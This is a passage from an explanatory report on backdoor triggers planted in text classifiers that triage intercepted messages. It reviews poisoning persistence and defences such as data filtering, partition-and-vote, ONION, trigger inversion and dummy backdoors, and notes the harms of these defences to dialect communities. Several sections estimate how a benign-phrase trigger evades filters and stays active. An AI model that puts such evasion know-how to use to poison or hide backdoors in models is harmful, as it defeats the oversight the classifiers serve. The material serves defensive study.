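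The shorter the retention limit, the more it matters that the group keeps sending messages with the trigger. Under a 30-day limit, for example, the trigger leaves the training data 30 days after the group stops using it. Corrected messages also expire after 30 days unless the agency keeps them longer. If they expire while harmless messages with the trigger continue to arrive, the trigger can become effective again.

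A neural classifier would probably learn little from most of these repetitions, since it already recognises them as harmless. False alarms are an exception. As the trigger fades, the classifier may again flag some of the group's harmless messages that look alarming, such as jokes about violence that contain the trigger phrase. Analysts would correctly mark them "of no interest", and the next round of training could strengthen the trigger again. The persistence experiments didn't test this, because their later training data contained no new harmless messages from the attacker.

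## How can an agency find and remove a trigger?

An agency can filter its training data, limit any one group's influence on training, or test and repair the finished classifier. Researchers have used all three against text backdoors with some success, but mostly in experiments with many poisoned examples that had wrong labels. An ordinary phrase that recurs in one group's harmless messages is harder to catch, because it looks statistically the same as a family saying.

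### Filtering the training data

To remove triggers, He and colleagues filtered the training data using the z-statistic, which measures how strongly a feature is associated with a label. They computed it for every word in the training set and discarded the examples containing any word whose value was at least 18 standard deviations from the average. To catch triggers in sentence structure, they did the same for paths through the parse tree, such as the one from the top of a sentence through a noun phrase and an adjective phrase to an adverb.

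The table shows success rates on BERT with both filters, after an attack that poisoned 20% of the training data and flipped the labels. The last column is for a model trained only on clean data, so it shows ordinary error.

| Trigger | Dataset | Unfiltered | Filtered | Clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | Film reviews | 100% | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| Inserted sentence | Film reviews | 100% | 3.4% | 2.9% |
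| Sentence structure | Film reviews | 95.9% | 29.7% | 16.9% |
| Sentence structure | Tweets | 99.9% | 59.3% | 59.0% |
| Sentence structure | News | 99.8% | 99.5% | 4.1% |

The filter removed almost all the effect of triggers that used rare words or inserted sentences on all four datasets in the study. It was less effective against triggers that used sentence structure. It discarded 93% of the poisoned examples from the news items, but the remaining 1,550 or so were enough for the attack to work as well as before. An agency therefore can't judge a filter by the share of poisoned examples it removes.

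The clean model's 59.0% on tweets is far above the 3.8% that Shen and colleagues measured on the same dataset. It isn't clear why, but the higher figure suggests that damage from rewriting may explain more of the structural attack's success on tweets than their result implied.

He and colleagues did not test style triggers. They suggest that defenders may need new features for new kinds of attack, such as those that use writing style.

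The filter would also miss "bring the ladder". If features had nothing to do with the labels, their z-statistics would have a standard deviation of about 1, so the cut-off would correspond to a *z* of about 18. Setting *p̂* to 1 in the formula gives the number of harmless messages that would have to contain a phrase before the filter caught it:

| Share of messages that are harmless | Messages needed for *z* = 18 |
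|---|---|
| 50% | 324 |
| 90% | about 2,900 |
| 99% | about 32,000 |

In real data the *z*-statistics vary more, so the filter would need even more messages. By contrast, if only 1% of messages are of interest, a word that appears in four of them and nowhere else has a *z* of about 20. The filter is therefore much better at finding triggers that cause false alarms than triggers that hide messages.

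An agency could lower the cut-off or balance the classes before computing the statistic. "Bring the ladder" would then stand out more, but so would many ordinary words that happen to be missing from the few messages of interest.

### Splitting the data and letting models vote

Partition-and-vote splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each, and gives every message the label that most models choose. Each poisoned example is in only one part, so it can change only one model's vote. Suppose 80 of 100 models would label a message "of interest". Twenty poisoned examples could change at most 20 votes, leaving a majority of 60 to 40. Reversing the result would take more than 30 changed votes.

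Gupta and Krishna tested this method and a variant of it. In the variant, the models from the separate parts relabel the whole training set, and a final model learns from the shares of votes that each label received. The agency then has to run only one model on incoming messages. These are the variant's best results against their stronger clean-label attack:

| Dataset | Parts | Success before | Success after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
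|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 100 | 100% | 13.3% | 95.3% | 88.1% |
| MNLI | 20 | 100% | 10.4% | 84.3% | 79.6% |
| Enron | 100 | 99.9% | 11.3% | 99.4% | 96.2% |

Plain voting did almost as well, at 16.9%, 10.7% and 12.6%. The final SST-2 model got 11.9% of clean examples wrong, so most of its remaining 13.3% is probably ordinary error. This is some of the strongest evidence for any defence here because the labels were correct, although the trigger was still a rare string.

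The number of parts made a large difference. With only five parts, the attack on the variant still succeeded 83.7% of the time on SST-2 and 67.4% on Enron. With only two parts, it succeeded 81.2% of the time on MNLI.

The method may have worked mainly because each model got too few poisoned examples to learn the trigger, rather than because clean models outvoted poisoned ones. The attack needed roughly 600 poisoned examples on SST-2. A random split into 100 parts would put about six in each, so nearly every model would be trained on some. Six were probably too few to teach a model the trigger, while the 120 or so in each part of a five-way split were enough.

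If an agency spreads one sender's messages over all the parts of the training data, each model trains on fewer of them, which may be enough to protect it. But if the sender has written enough messages to teach the trigger to every model, the models all make the same mistake and voting doesn't help.

An agency could prevent this by putting all of one sender's messages in the same part, so that they directly influence only one vote. Twenty people who share a phrase could still influence 20 votes, unless the agency knows they are in contact and keeps their messages together. Gupta and Krishna didn't test a split by sender, so this remedy is an inference.

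Splitting the training data into many parts also leaves each triage model with few messages of interest. If an agency has 1,000 of them and makes 100 parts, each model gets only 10. Fewer parts might be enough against a weak trigger. If the agency divides the smaller toy set at random into five parts, each contains 40 of the 200 ladder messages. In naive Bayes, the phrase's factor then falls from 22 to 4.6, because each model has less evidence that the phrase never occurs in messages of interest. The earlier message about an attack scores 69% instead of 31%, and all five models flag it.

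The method also takes more computing time. Gupta and Krishna needed about 1.5 hours to train one BERT model on SST-2 and 13.2 hours for 20 parts.

### Testing the words of an incoming message

Some defences leave the trained classifier unchanged and look for triggers in the messages it receives. ONION, a method from 2021, uses a language model to measure how improbable a sentence is. It leaves out each word in turn, and deletes the word if the sentence becomes much more probable without it. This works for a stray "cf", but is unlikely to catch "bring the ladder" because that is a normal phrase in a normal sentence.

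The results for rare words vary. In Gupta and Krishna's experiments with ONION, attacks still succeeded 18% to 31% of the time. Clean accuracy fell to between 56% and 66%, because ONION deleted so many useful words that the film-review classifier did little better than guessing. Gupta and Krishna also ranked the SST-2 training sentences by improbability, but only three of the top 100 were poisoned. Finding 80% of the poisoned sentences would have meant reading about 20,000 sentences. When He and colleagues used ONION to clean the training data instead, attacks still succeeded about 99% of the time.

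*Defense Against Syntactic Textual Backdoor Attacks with Token Substitution* (Li, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a test for structural triggers. The test replaces the common words that carry a sentence's meaning with words that the classifier strongly associates with another class. It keeps rare words, along with the words and punctuation that hold the sentence together. If the label changes, the classifier was probably responding to the meaning. If the classifier confidently gives the same label in more than eight of ten such tests, the method flags the sentence. In one example, the backdoored classifier still labeled a sentence positive after the replacements changed "his story is in pain" to "his rumor sucks in pain".

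The test caught 84% to 100% of sentences with structural triggers and almost every inserted sentence. ONION caught only 1% to 31% of the structural triggers and less than 1% of the inserted sentences. But Li and colleagues' precision figures imply that their test also flagged 1% to 17% of clean sentences, depending on the model and dataset. If one message in 10,000 contained a trigger, there would be roughly 100 to 1,700 false alarms for each real trigger. The computing time is manageable, at about 30 seconds per 1,000 texts on one graphics processor, or a little over eight hours per million.

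Li and colleagues acknowledge that the test may fail when the trigger is in words that carry meaning. If "bring" and "ladder" are common in the agency's data, the test replaces both, which destroys the trigger. The label then changes, and the test marks the message as clean. They didn't try the test on style triggers, but it would probably fail in the same way on a style that consists largely of word choice.

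### Searching a trained classifier for its trigger

Trigger search, also called trigger inversion, looks for a change to a text that makes the classifier switch to the target class. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *BadLLM-TG*, gave this task to a large language model, Llama-3.3-70B. The method has three steps:

- It trains the suspect classifier and finds the examples on which its confidence varies most early in training. The commonest label among them is taken as the target class.
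- The language model looks for patterns in texts from that class, rewrites other texts to include them, and refines its guess according to how the classifier responds.
- It adds the trigger it has found to the training texts, keeps the labels those texts had, and trains the classifier again so that the trigger no longer predicts a label.

In one case, the language model found the trigger "cf" in three rounds. The table compares the method with ONION, using reported success rates averaged over three datasets. Each attack poisoned 20% of the training data.

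| Trigger | No defence | ONION | Trigger search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 93% | 12% | 15% |
| Inserted sentence | 100% | 88% | 5% |
| Biblical style | 85% | 82% | 19% |
| Sentence structure | 95% | 94% | 19% |

Trigger search is the only method in this section with good results against a style trigger in a text classifier. Accuracy on clean text fell by about three percentage points on average. The largest drop, from 90.6% to 70.3%, was for a structural trigger in film reviews.

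Zhang and colleagues varied the poisoning rate from 10% to 40%, far above what a surveillance target could probably achieve. The search begins with patterns in examples from the target class, and at lower rates few of those examples would contain the trigger. A random sample of 100 harmless messages from the larger toy set, for instance, would most likely not include "bring the ladder". The search could also return a phrase that really does indicate a harmless message, so an analyst would have to decide whether the phrase is a trigger.

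IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, has run a program called TrojAI on finding backdoors in finished models. An agency that trains its own triage classifier has an advantage over one that inspects someone else's model, because it has the training data and can search it for every message that contains a suspected trigger.

### Planting a second backdoor

Three studies from 2026 removed backdoors without finding the trigger. The defender trains the model to remove a different backdoor whose trigger is known, and this training also weakens the unknown one. All three tested language models that write replies, so it is uncertain whether the method works on triage classifiers.

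Kim and Lee planted four triggers of their own, such as "mn" and "bb", in 4% of the training data and paired them with strings of random words. They then trained the model on 128 clean examples, with and without the planted triggers, rewarding it for replying normally instead of with the random words. This reduced the success rate of attacks that made a model insult its users from between 49% and 96% to less than 1%. The method worked whether the attacker's trigger was a rare string, a fixed sentence, a sentence structure or rewriting by another language model. The share of instructions that Qwen3-8B followed correctly fell by one to six percentage points.

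Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, looked at why this works. They compared how different triggers change a model's internal activity when both are meant to make it comply with harmful requests. In the middle and later layers, the changes were similar even when one trigger was a string and the other a style. They therefore planted a backdoor with the trigger "BadMagic" and trained the model to refuse harmful requests that contained it. The table shows how often three unknown triggers still worked on Llama-3.1-8B:

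| Unknown trigger | Before | Extra training on refusals only | Planted backdoor removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.8% | 57.6% | 1.0% |
| Shakespearean style | 92.9% | 87.9% | 7.1% |
| Sentence structure | 77.8% | 24.2% | 2.0% |

The defender has to know what the unknown backdoor is meant to do. Iwahana and colleagues found that removing a backdoor that produced insults did not reliably remove one that made the model comply with harmful requests. Triage may be easier, because a classifier with two labels can only make two kinds of mistake, and an agency could plant and remove a backdoor for each. Iwahana and colleagues did not test attackers who know about the defence and try to make their backdoor work differently.

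Bouger and colleagues found that removing one backdoor from Llama-3.1-8B didn't always remove others. Removing the one that switched the output to German also removed the one that switched it to French, but two backdoors that each produced a fixed sentence mostly survived the removal of others. This could matter for triage, where a backdoor would also produce a fixed answer, although a label is much simpler than a sentence. All the triggers were sets of three rare words, so the results don't show whether removing a backdoor with such a trigger would also remove one triggered by style or structure.

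### Checks based on the sender

Most of these experiments do not use information about where each training example came from. An agency usually knows which phone number or account sent a message, so it can run several further checks. These checks are inferred from how backdoors form, not taken from the results of the experiments above.

The agency can test the classifier on people whose messages were not in the training data. Geirhos and colleagues cite a pneumonia model that did badly on scans from new hospitals. Similarly, a triage classifier that relies on people's habits should do worse on new senders than on new messages from familiar ones. A gap would be a warning, but it wouldn't identify the trigger, and it could also reflect differences in dialect or subject. A backdoor could also exist without a gap, because the new senders may never use the trigger.

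A more specific check is to retrain the classifier without one group's messages and compare the two classifiers. The agency would list phrases that the group uses much more often than other people do, add them to known messages of interest, and score those messages with both classifiers. In the toy example, if the classifier ignores a phrase it has never seen, the message about an attack would score 31% with the group's messages in the training data and 91% without them.

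Two neural classifiers can also differ by chance, so the agency would need to repeat the training several times and compare the difference with the effect of removing a similar number of messages from other people. Even one run for each of 1,000 groups would take about two months on a single machine, at 1.5 hours per run.

This check would take less computation if the agency split the training data by sender and trained a separate model on each part. If all of a group's messages are in one part, the models for the other parts have already been trained without them. A message is worth inspecting if the model trained on the group's messages classifies it as harmless but the other models flag it.

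The third check is to read a random sample of the messages that the classifier did not flag. If one in 10,000 is of interest, an analyst would have to read about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. The agency could reduce that number by first filtering the messages with a general language model that has never trained on the intercepts. Suppose the model selects 1% of them, including half of those the classifier missed. One in 200 of the selected messages would then be of interest, and reading about 600 would give the same chance. The agency should still read a random sample of the unfiltered messages, because the language model will also miss some kinds of messages.

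A missed message shows only that the classifier made a mistake. To test whether a phrase caused it, the agency can remove the phrase and score the message again. If the score rises sharply, the agency can check the training data for the same phrase.

### When ordinary speech looks like a trigger

Many verbal habits correlate with a label by accident. A family may end every text with the same blessing, or a region may have its own word for "later". If nearly all the messages containing such a phrase are harmless, the phrase has the same statistics as a planted trigger, so counting words can't reveal whether anyone planted it.

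Planted triggers would probably be much rarer than private sayings. If an agency's archive contained 1,000 groups with a saying of their own and one group with a planted trigger, a search that found every suspicious phrase would return about 1,000 innocent groups along with the one that planted a trigger. Where a vague suspicion can lead to detention, treating every hit as evidence of deception could have serious consequences for the innocent groups.

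A common religious formula can look more suspicious than a real trigger. Suppose "God willing" appears in 1,000 messages of the smaller toy set, 850 of them harmless and 150 of interest. Its z-statistic has a size of 5.3, compared with 4.7 for "bring the ladder", although "God willing" is only 1.6 times as common in messages of interest as in harmless ones. A high *z* means that an association is unlikely to be chance, but even a weak association gets a high *z* if the phrase is common enough.

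Discarding the suspicious messages can also harm the people who wrote them. The combined filter from He and colleagues discarded between 3.5% and 38% of the clean examples. This barely changed average accuracy, but an average can hide a large effect on a small community.

Suppose a dialect phrase appears in 1,000 harmless messages and 20 messages of interest in the smaller toy set, which gives it a *z* of 8.6. An agency that lowered the cut-off far enough to catch "bring the ladder" would catch this phrase too. In naive Bayes, the phrase favours "of no interest" by a factor of about 5. If the agency discards the 1,000 harmless messages and keeps the 20 of interest, the phrase favours "of interest" by a factor of about 170, and the classifier will tend to flag everyone who uses it. Discarding all 1,020 messages avoids this but leaves the classifier with few examples of how people in that community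 normally write.

ONION could also be unfair to speakers of a dialect. A language model trained mainly on standard text would probably assign their words low probabilities, so ONION would delete more of those words and leave the classifier less of each message to classify.

Deleting only the phrase does less damage than deleting the messages that contain it. The classifier can still learn from everything else those people wrote, and the agency can do this without deciding whether anyone planted the phrase. The agency should not replace the phrase with a marker, because a marker that appeared only there would predict the label just as well. It also has to delete the phrase from incoming messages before scoring them, but show analysts the original text, since the phrase may affect the message's meaning.
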